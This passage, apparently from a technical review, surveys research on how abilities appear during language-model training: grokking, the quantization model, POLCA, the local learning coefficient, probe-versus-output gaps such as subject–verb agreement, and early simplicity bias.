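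*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a smooth metric can improve without the model learning the task. If the correct answers are evenly spread across four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better), although neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper concludes that abilities appear when the pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains with continuous metrics (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as cases where the choice of metric doesn't explain the sudden improvement.

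I think Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in exact-match accuracy is, by itself, weak evidence of a jump in anything else. They compared finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. Something inside the model may still change abruptly. Their argument assumes that per-token accuracy rises smoothly on average, and an average can rise smoothly even if every item in it jumps.

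### Many small jumps in a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this possibility. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in discrete units, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. If the $k$-th quantum helps on a fraction $p_k$ of predictions, and each lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, then

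$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L_n-L_\infty\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss after $n$ quanta and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain after learning all of them. With α = 1, the first quantum removes 61% of the removable loss, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%. After 1, 10 and 100 quanta, the model still has 39%, 5.8% and 0.6% of the removable loss. These points lie close to a smooth power law, the pattern that researchers find when they plot loss against model size or training data. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the tenth takes 100 times as long as the first, so the later jumps are both tiny and far apart.

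The theory holds on an artificial task. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks without attention on 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. They made some subtasks much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, but the average loss followed a smooth power law.

The theory fits language models less well. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved over several sizes. They call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, like traits that depend on one gene or on many. If the theory is right, predicting a polygenic token uses several quanta. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because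 enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

Other papers offer rival accounts. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantisation model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

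### Finding hidden jumps with POLCA

To find such jumps without deciding in advance which skills to look for, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss in two ways. They follow each example separately, and they divide each change in its loss among directions in the space of the model's weights. They call the method POLCA, for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. For an example $x$ and weights $\theta_t$ at checkpoint $t$,

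$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\approx\sum_b\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

plus a correction for curvature. Each $b$ is a direction along which the loss curved strongly at some checkpoint. Suppose a step moves the weights by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the example's loss has slopes of −3 and 2 along them. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. An ordinary loss curve shows only the net drop of 0.1.

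Adding up these contributions over training gives each example one curve per direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues then group examples with similarly shaped curves, assuming that these examples depend on the same skill.

They first trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position but not by whether they required a carry. In the group with the most carries, only 51% of the digits involved one. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, and carries formed a group of their own along one of the first two directions. They then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Some groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

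The evidence for skills is better than the evidence for sudden improvements. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if this comes after the ordinary loss has levelled off. By this definition, 35.5% of the POLCA groups in the addition model had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But even a gradual curve has a point where it accelerates most, so the count reflects when the changes happened, not how sharp they were. The researchers also discarded examples whose loss rose along a direction, which removed nearly half of the digits on average.

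POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and so far the researchers have used it only on these small models. They also note that a single direction could mix several concepts, as a neuron can.

### Grokking in modular addition

Grokking is the best-understood case of a sudden improvement with gradual changes underneath. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it becomes almost perfect on new ones too. Power and others reported this in 2022. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside one such network.

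Their one-layer transformer had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so the answer for 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs) and then rose to nearly 100%.

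The finished network uses a version of the Clock algorithm described earlier, with five frequencies, $w_k=2\pi k/113$ with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into their sines and cosines at each frequency. The attention and MLP layers then combine these according to two identities:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb$$

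The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50, where the right answer is 37, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 with $k$ = 14. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5, 45 scores about 1.4 and 38 scores about −2.

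Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When they kept only the logit terms the algorithm uses, the loss fell by 70%, so the other terms were slightly harmful. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP activations that hold the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

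### Progress measures and the three stages

Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities computed from a model's internals that track a mechanism while it is still forming. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, so it measures how well the new algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do by memorization alone.

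| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network builds the general algorithm over 8,000 epochs, while its training and test losses change little. The sudden improvement comes afterwards, when weight decay removes the memorised answers.

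A gradual exchange between circuits can have an abrupt effect on accuracy. Suppose the general circuit gives the right answer to an unseen pair a logit of $g$, while the memorising circuit gives some wrong answer a logit of $m$. If $g$ rises slowly from 2 to 8 while $m$ falls from 8 to 2, accuracy on such pairs jumps from 0 to 100% when they cross. This is partly the same threshold effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. In grokking, however, the model's method also changes, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this.

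Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. Another network might use different frequencies, and nobody would know which ones to track until it had finished training. The researchers also say that their measures don't predict when the jump will happen.

### Competition between memorising and generalising

This leaves the question of why training replaces memorised answers that already fit the training data perfectly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer that the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. Training minimises

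$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where θ is the vector of all weights and α here sets the strength of weight decay. If two circuits answer the training questions equally well, moving weight from the less efficient one to the more efficient one lowers the total. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is also slower to learn, because the network then memorises first. In a simulation with two lookup tables standing in for the circuits, grokking disappeared when Varma and colleagues made the general circuit less efficient or made both equally fast to learn.

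In this theory, whether training favours memorising or a general rule depends on the size of the dataset. Memorising takes more squared weight with every new example, but a general rule covers new examples without any increase. Suppose the general circuit needs 100 units of squared weight and memorising needs 0.05 units per example. Training then favours memorising at 1,000 examples, where it takes only 50 units, and the general circuit at 4,000, where memorising would take 200. The two need the same amount at 2,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

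They used this to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In the first, which they call ungrokking, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising and lose its ability to generalise if it continues training on far fewer examples than the critical number. In the second, neither circuit should dominate near the critical number, and a delayed improvement might stop partway. They found both effects, including a network whose test accuracy rose late and levelled off at 83%. Correctly predicting new effects is much better evidence for the theory than explaining the original curves. The theory also implies that the critical number shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, since weight decay penalises both circuits by the same rule.

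Other research suggests that competition under weight decay is one of several routes to grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without some form of regularisation, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without weight decay. In that model, leftover contributions from irrelevant features can delay good test accuracy even after the model has nearly learned the useful feature. A network's initial weights also matter. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller, weaker network and copied its embeddings into the main one, which then generalised without the delay. These results don't contradict Varma's team, who claim only that their conditions are sufficient for grokking.

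### Does grokking happen in language-model pretraining?

Grokking, as Power and others defined it, requires a network to see a fixed set of examples many times. A language model usually makes about one pass over its text, so each batch is mostly new, and there is no long period in which the training loss is near zero while the test loss stays high. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) argues that researchers therefore have to redefine the term for pretraining, where the data are also mixed, partly duplicated and relevant to many tasks.

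*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) offers one such definition. The study tracked models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on five grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a test that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones. It split the test items by the model's exposure to them in the training text. One group stood in for training examples and the other for unseen ones. Accuracy consistently became high on the first group before it did on the second.

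This is a delay in generalisation, but I don't think it is evidence of the mechanism found in modular addition. A model that gradually extended a rule from familiar to unfamiliar cases would show the same delay without building and then removing a memorising circuit. The model may also have seen the grammatical rule in other sentences, despite the split.

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining. The looser lesson that a mechanism can form before the behaviour it supports does seem to carry over. In a BERT-style masked language model they cite, attention patterns that follow syntax formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. They also cite attention circuits that form during a plateau in fact learning.

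### The local learning coefficient

Progress measures require a detailed understanding of one mechanism. Some researchers want a quantity that would reveal internal changes in any network, and the leading candidate is the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which different parameters can give the same predictions.

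The coefficient measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard becomes stricter. Take all the weights near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within ε of the loss there. As ε goes to zero, the volume of this set behaves as

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

where λ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases.

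Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is below ε when $|w|<\epsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and λ = 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first interval shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2. The second minimum is more degenerate, meaning the weight can move further with almost no effect on the loss. Curvature doesn't fully capture this degeneracy, because the second derivative of $w^4$ at zero is 0, the same as for a weight that has no effect on the loss.

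If $d$ weights each have a separate quadratic effect, λ is $d/2$, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. So the coefficient is roughly half the number of weights that matter, where those that matter only slightly count for less. It measures the solution's complexity, which can change during training even though the number of weights doesn't.

Researchers can't calculate the volume for a real network, so they estimate λ by sampling weights near $w^*$:

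$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\big(\mathbb E[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and an extra term keeps the samples close to $w^*$. If we ignore that term, the average loss under the sampling distribution is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so the formula gives the correct values, 1/2 and 1/4.

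### Why the coefficient might mark stages

Watanabe's theory links the coefficient to sudden change through Bayesian inference, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates it with the data. The probability concentrates where the free energy is lowest, and the two leading terms of the free energy are

$$F_n\approx n\,\ell_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n$$

The first term favours accurate solutions and the second favours simple ones. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 20. The simple solution has the lower free energy until about 9,100 examples, when the complex one takes over, so the switch is abrupt even though the amount of data grows steadily.

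Language models learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested whether the analogy is useful. They estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They drew a boundary between stages wherever the λ curve flattened out, which gave five stages, and then looked for changes in the model within each. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage, and induction heads in the fourth, along with in-context learning.

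Other training runs went through similar stages. In a second, smaller transformer that fitted linear relationships from examples in its input, standard measures of curvature didn't show the clear boundaries that the coefficient did. These results are decent evidence that the coefficient responds to real changes. However, the theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by keeping the samples close to the current weights. The paper's title now has "and" in place of "drives", which fits the evidence better because the experiments show only that the stages coincide with other changes.

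According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), George Wang and others in the same group later used refined versions of the local learning coefficient to follow how attention heads differentiate and specialise during training. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) applied the original coefficient to transformers that learn to sort numbers.

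More recent work has mostly extended the theory. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends it to reinforcement learning and describes the theory's link to stages in ordinary training as conjectural. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) says that applying its analysis to a full transformer would need more work.

Barez and colleagues object that the evidence is largely retrospective. Researchers have estimated the coefficient on saved checkpoints and matched its changes to events they already knew about, such as the formation of induction heads. Nobody has used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. Deciding where a noisy curve has flattened also takes judgement, which makes it easier to find a boundary near an event whose date is already known. In a convincing test, researchers would fix the rule for locating boundaries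 in advance, apply it to a new run during training, and predict a change before any behavioural score moves. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads does make predictions in advance, but it uses no measurements from inside the network.

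## When a model can be said to have learned a concept

To predict when a model will learn something, researchers first have to decide what counts as having learned it. Take subject–verb agreement, the rule that makes "are" the right continuation of "The keys to the cabinet". There are four criteria, and each can give a different date:

- Decodability: a probe can read from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural.
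- Loss sensitivity: the next-token loss depends strongly on the direction that separates singular from plural.
- Sufficiency: a small part of the activation is enough, on its own, for the model to keep predicting "are".
- Expression: the model gives "are" a higher logit than "is".

If a model expresses a concept in its output, a linear probe can decode that concept, at least from the last layer. The difference between two logits is a linear function of the final residual vector, so if a model always gives the correct verb the higher logit, the difference between its unembedding vectors for "are" and "is" is a perfect linear probe for number. But a concept can be decodable without being expressed, and a model can spend part of its training in that state.

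### Readable at step 512, expressed by step 2,000

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared how often a subject's number could be decoded from a model with how often the model expressed it, using 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". Half had plural subjects, and the noun nearest the verb was always singular. At step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-1B's final residual vector identified the subject's number in 97% of cases, but the model preferred the right verb in 50%. By step 2,000, both figures were 100%. Pythia-6.9B followed the same course, with 93% and 50% at step 512.

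These probe results are fairly trustworthy. The probe scored 45% on the untrained 1B network. The researchers always tested it on nouns that weren't in the probe's training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural.

The 50% is harder to interpret, because a model gets that score if it gives "is" the higher logit on every prompt. Suppose the "are" logit minus the "is" logit is −1 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones. This difference separates the two perfectly, but "is" always has the higher logit, perhaps because it is the more common word. A probe avoids this problem because it learns its own threshold, whereas comparing the two logits fixes the threshold at zero. Part of the gap at step 512 could therefore come from a general bias toward "is" rather than a failure to pass on the subject's number.

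### Splitting a change in a logit

At step 1,000 of training, Pythia-1B preferred the correct verb on 80% of the prompts, but not on "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the unembedding from the end of training to the step-1,000 residual vector for that prompt, "are" scored higher than the incorrect verb.

This can happen because a logit depends on two things that both change during training. If $h$ is the final residual vector and $w$ is a token's unembedding vector, the logit is $h\cdot w$. When training changes them by $\Delta h$ and $\Delta w$, the new logit is $(h+\Delta h)\cdot(w+\Delta w)$. Multiplying this out and subtracting the old logit gives

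$$\Delta\ell=\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w$$

The three terms are the effect of changing only the hidden state, the effect of changing only the unembedding, and an extra effect of changing both. The margin between "are" and "is" splits the same way if $w$ is the difference between their unembedding vectors. Suppose that at first $h$ = (1, 1) and $w$ = (0.2, −0.5), so the margin is −0.3 and the model scores "is" higher. By the end of training, $h$ = (2, 1) and $w$ = (1, −0.5), so the margin is 1.5. Of the 1.8 increase, 0.2 comes from the hidden state, 0.8 from the unembedding and 0.8 from changing both together. Using the final unembedding with the old hidden state adds only the 0.8 from the unembedding, which raises the margin to 0.5 and changes the answer to "are".

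An output score at two checkpoints can't separate these terms. Smoother metrics like those Schaeffer and colleagues recommended don't help, because they are calculated from the same logits.

### Is a swapped unembedding a fair test?

A swap assumes that the coordinates mean the same thing at both checkpoints, much as the logit lens assumes that they mean the same thing at different layers. If training only rotated the coordinates, the model's own predictions would not change, but the later unembedding could still decode the earlier state incorrectly.

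He and colleagues checked for this by rotating the final unembedding to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible. The swap had raised accuracy on the agreement prompts from 80% to 92.5% without the rotation, but with it accuracy fell to 56.6%. The original gain is therefore weak evidence that the early hidden state already held the needed information and only the unembedding couldn't yet use it. The drop doesn't prove that the gain was an accident, since a rotation fitted to about 50,000 tokens could easily disturb the one difference that matters here.

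The results at step 512 also count against that explanation for agreement. He and colleagues applied the unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints to the step-512 hidden states, and even the best got only 49% of the prompts right. Perhaps the hidden state still had to change so that it encoded grammatical number along the direction that separates "are" from "is".

The evidence of a lag is better for next-token prediction in general. The unembedding from step 1,000 lowered Pythia-1B's loss by 1.50 nats on hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats on those from step 512. In a check on part of the text, early states still did best with a later unembedding after rotation. However, the text came from Wikipedia in nine languages, and English made up only 2.3% of the predictions. For English, the best swap lowered the loss by 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512, and the step-1,000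 unembedding raised the loss at step 256 by 0.73 nats. The lag therefore seems small in English, which makes up most of Pythia's training data.

### How the unembedding develops

He and colleagues tracked the unembedding through training by fitting a crosscoder to its weights instead of to activations. They gave the crosscoder each token's unembedding vector at 32 checkpoints, in place of activations from 32 sources. This let them follow one set of features through training without running any text through the model. They then looked for the period when several kinds of change, such as growth and rotation of the features' directions, coincided most.

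In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, this reorganisation window ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training (roughly 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens). Of 21 dictionaries fitted with different settings, 20 gave the same window. OLMo 2 7B's score peaked 1–3% of the way through its main training stage, but that peak wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

Word meanings appear in the unembedding at around the same time. He and colleagues trained probes to tell from a token's unembedding vector whether it belonged to a category such as animals, using 35 categories from the dictionary database WordNet. For Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories appeared decodable by step 1,000. The result for nouns describing relations was an artefact, as that probe never rose above chance when the researchers stopped splitting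 variants such as "dog" and "Dog" between the two halves of the data.

Training experiments give the most direct evidence that the unembedding affects when a model expresses what it has learned. He et al. trained 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same 10 billion tokens, changing only the learning rate of the unembedding. They compared a probe for how common the next token is with the frequency class of the model's top prediction.

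| Unembedding learning rate | Median peak of its features | Gap between probe and output closes by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × usual | Step 128 | Step 2,048 |
| Usual | Step 64 | Step 1,024 |
| 4 × usual | Step 32 | Step 1,024 |

The slower the unembedding learned, the larger the early gap was. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest unembedding had a loss 1.20 nats below the usual one, but by the end of training all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. In a fourth run, halving the warm-up period left the peak at step 64.

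These runs are small, with only one per setting. The unembedding holds about 42% of the models' parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The probe also tested word frequency, not grammar. An unembedding that learns faster also changes the hidden states, because the gradients that train them pass through it.

The window also matters for other early events, including the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, so a change in the unembedding could affect it. Their prefix-matching score is computed from attention weights, so it doesn't have this problem.

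### Concept Energy

A probe doesn't show whether training is still acting on a concept. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, proposed a measure of this called Concept Energy. It uses the gradient $g$ of the next-token loss with respect to an activation, which gives the effect on the loss of moving that activation slightly in each direction. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's directions for a concept, the concept's share of the squared gradient is

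$$\pi=\frac{\sum\lVert U^{\top}g\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

where both sums run over many positions in ordinary text. A random subspace with $k$ of the stream's $d$ dimensions would get a share of $k/d$ on average. Concept Energy compares the real share with this baseline, then subtracts the same quantity for a control probe trained on random labels:

$$CE=\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k/d}-\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k/d}$$

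Grammatical number has two values, so its probe has one direction. In a stream with 1,024 dimensions, a random direction gets about 0.1% of the squared gradient. If the grammatical-number direction gets 0.8% and the control direction gets 0.2%, Concept Energy is 3 − 1 = 2, so the loss is four times as sensitive to the real direction as to the control, measured by squared gradient.

Wang and colleagues studied 12 concepts, including parts of speech, kinds of named entity and how common a word is, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They compared the timing of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with that of the steepest rise in probe selectivity, which is the probe's score minus its score on random labels. They counted the two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410M model and 9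 in the 1B model.

The order depends heavily on choosing the first peak. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one.

| Event used to date Concept Energy | Before the rise in selectivity, 410M | Before the rise in selectivity, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Highest peak | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Half of the total positive area reached | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

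The first peak is a reasonable marker of when training starts to act on a concept, but using it favours the hypothesis that Concept Energy comes first. The results support the weaker claim that the loss is often already sensitive to a concept's directions while the concept is becoming decodable.

Subject-verb agreement doesn't follow the main pattern. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, selectivity rose most steeply around step 297 and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, close enough to count as simultaneous. Accuracy on a set of grammar tests rose most steeply between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000; the reported figure of 1,414 is their geometric midpoint. The probe's early date also calls for some caution, because the last word before the verb is enough to correctly predict whether the verb is singular or plural 84.7% of the time on these sentences, and the probe took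 roughly 1,000 steps to reach 93%.

For many concepts, Concept Energy falls after its peak while the probe's score stays high. The fall doesn't mean the model has lost the concept. One possible reason for the fall is that gradients shrink on predictions the model already gets right, so other errors make up more of the total. Wang and colleagues also warn that Concept Energy isn't evidence that a model uses a concept, because it measures how the loss would respond to a change that nobody makes.

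### What is enough to sustain a prediction

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, did change the activations. They studied seven models at eight checkpoints each: three Pythias of up to 410 million parameters, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo and three masked models of the same general kind as BERT. They split each activation into directions $v_i$ with strengths $u_i$, gave every direction a weight $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and put the weighted version back into the model:

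$$\hat h=b+\sum_i z_i\,u_i\,v_i,\qquad \min_z\; D_{KL}\big(p(h)\,\Vert\,p(\hat h)\big)+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset. The first part of the objective penalises any change in the model's predictions, and the second penalises keeping too much.

The median model needed only 6.6% of the total possible weight, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. When Bernas and colleagues instead chose weights to rebuild the activation as accurately as possible, they had to keep 73%. The 6.6% version barely resembled the original activation. Its squared error was 96% as large as if they had replaced every activation with the average. This can happen when later layers don't use most of the variance in an activation. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 24 and 1, and the later layers use only the second. Dropping the first loses 96% of the variance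 and changes no prediction.

This is good evidence that most of the variation in an activation has little effect on the next token. It doesn't show when the model learned any particular concept, because the directions have no labels and the researchers didn't match them from one checkpoint to the next. The objective also preserves the model's predictions whether or not they are correct. Early in training, when predictions depend little on the context, very little may be enough to preserve them. In the Pythia models, the selected weights disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints, which fits this explanation.

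He and colleagues tested whether a few features were enough to produce agreement, though only on hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B. Accuracy on the agreement prompts was 90% when they rebuilt the final unembedding from all 24,576 crosscoder features, 93.8% when they kept only the eight features that most favoured the right verb, and 48.7% when they removed those eight.

On another task, where the model had to complete "84 is greater than" with a smaller number, it scored 51.2% with the full rebuilt unembedding but 89.4% with only eight selected features. The other features had been cancelling out the effect of those eight. Because a part can be sufficient for a behaviour that the whole doesn't show, a sufficiency test also has to measure the unaltered model's behaviour.

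| Criterion | Model | Result for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Pythia-410M | Steepest rise around step 300 |
| Decodability | Pythia-1B | 97% at step 512 |
| Loss sensitivity | Pythia-410M | First peak around step 360 |
| Sufficiency | Pythia-1B | Eight features enough at step 1,000, the only step tested |
| Expression | Pythia-1B | 50% at step 512, 80% at step 1,000, 100% at step 2,000 |
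| Expression | Pythia-410M | Steepest rise around step 1,400 |

### What a probe adds

He and colleagues also tested prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" At the end of training, a probe on Pythia-6.9B found the right answer nearly 100% of the time, while the model's own output favored it 63% of the time. This gap doesn't show that the model knows more than it outputs, because the probe already scored 86% on the untrained network, which can't know that 84 is greater than 64. That knowledge came from the probe, which can learn a value for each number from its labelled examples because even a random network passes on which two numbers are in the prompt.

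The agreement probe couldn't rely on memorisation. It could identify a noun it had never seen as plural only if the model represented that noun like other plurals. The two cases suggest that researchers should hold out from the probe's training data the items whose properties it might memorise, and run the same probe on an untrained network.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a much larger gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked it which sentence they had altered. They also used a probe to predict the altered sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

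| Training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | Not reported |
| 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The gap at 8.4 billion tokens can be explained without a slow unembedding. The probe learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none and had to interpret an unusual question, which it may have been unable to do that early in training.

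The result for the untrained network also shows that architecture alone can make something decodable. When a disturbance is large, attention carries traces of it to later positions even if the weights are random. Rubin and colleagues therefore argue that a model can report correctly on an altered sentence without having any general ability to inspect its own computation. The size of the gap depends on the set-up. Moving the disturbance from layer 0 to layer 6 lowered the released model's score from 89.6% to 37.7%, and the researchers chose the setting in the table after looking at a wider range.

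### Which criterion suits which question

Someone who wants to find the text that taught a model about plurals should find when plurality first became decodable, testing on new nouns and comparing against an untrained baseline. Using the model's output to date the learning could point to text from much later in training, when updates were mainly changing how the information reached the logits. Concept Energy is more useful for testing whether the loss is still sensitive to a concept that is already decodable.

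To show that a model uses a concept at a given checkpoint, researchers must intervene on the model at that checkpoint. He et al. removed the directions of their eight agreement features from Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000. This reduced the states' length by at most 1%, but accuracy, measured with the model's own unembedding, fell from 78% to 50%. The model was therefore already using those directions.

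If the question is what a user would see, only the model's output matters, and a test that compares two candidate words can be too lenient. On prompts like "The author that admires the senators", the fully trained Pythia-6.9B gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one 75% of the time, but the right verb was never the most probable of all tokens.

Forecasting is the hardest case. Early outputs can make a model look less capable than it will soon be, but a good probe score doesn't mean that the outputs will become equally accurate. On the same kind of prompt, a probe on Pythia-1B scored 100% by step 512, while the model preferred the right verb in 22% of cases at that point and in only 79% at the end of training.

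## The order in which language models learn

By step 2,000 of training, Pythia-1B gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one on all of He et al.'s prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". It had already learned simpler things, such as which words are common and which tend to follow one another. Many researchers think networks typically learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. The evidence for this is good for roughly the first thousand steps of Pythia's training but more mixed after that, partly because "simple" can mean short, common, tied to a single word, or coarse, and these meanings sometimes lead to opposite predictions.

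### From single words to pairs

A unigram model gives each token its overall frequency in the training text and ignores the context. A bigram model uses only the previous token, and longer n-gram models use the previous two or more. To see which of these a network resembles at a given checkpoint, researchers can measure how far its predictions $P$ are from the simpler model's predictions $Q$, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

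$$D_{KL}(P\Vert Q)=\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Suppose only three words can follow "The keys to the cabinet". With invented numbers, a network might go through these stages:

| Predictions | "of" | "is" | "are" | Distance from unigram | Distance from bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Bigram model, after "cabinet" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0 |
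| Network, very early | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Network, somewhat later | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Network, fully trained | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.37 |

The network first resembles the unigram model, then the bigram model, and finally neither, because it has started to use "keys".

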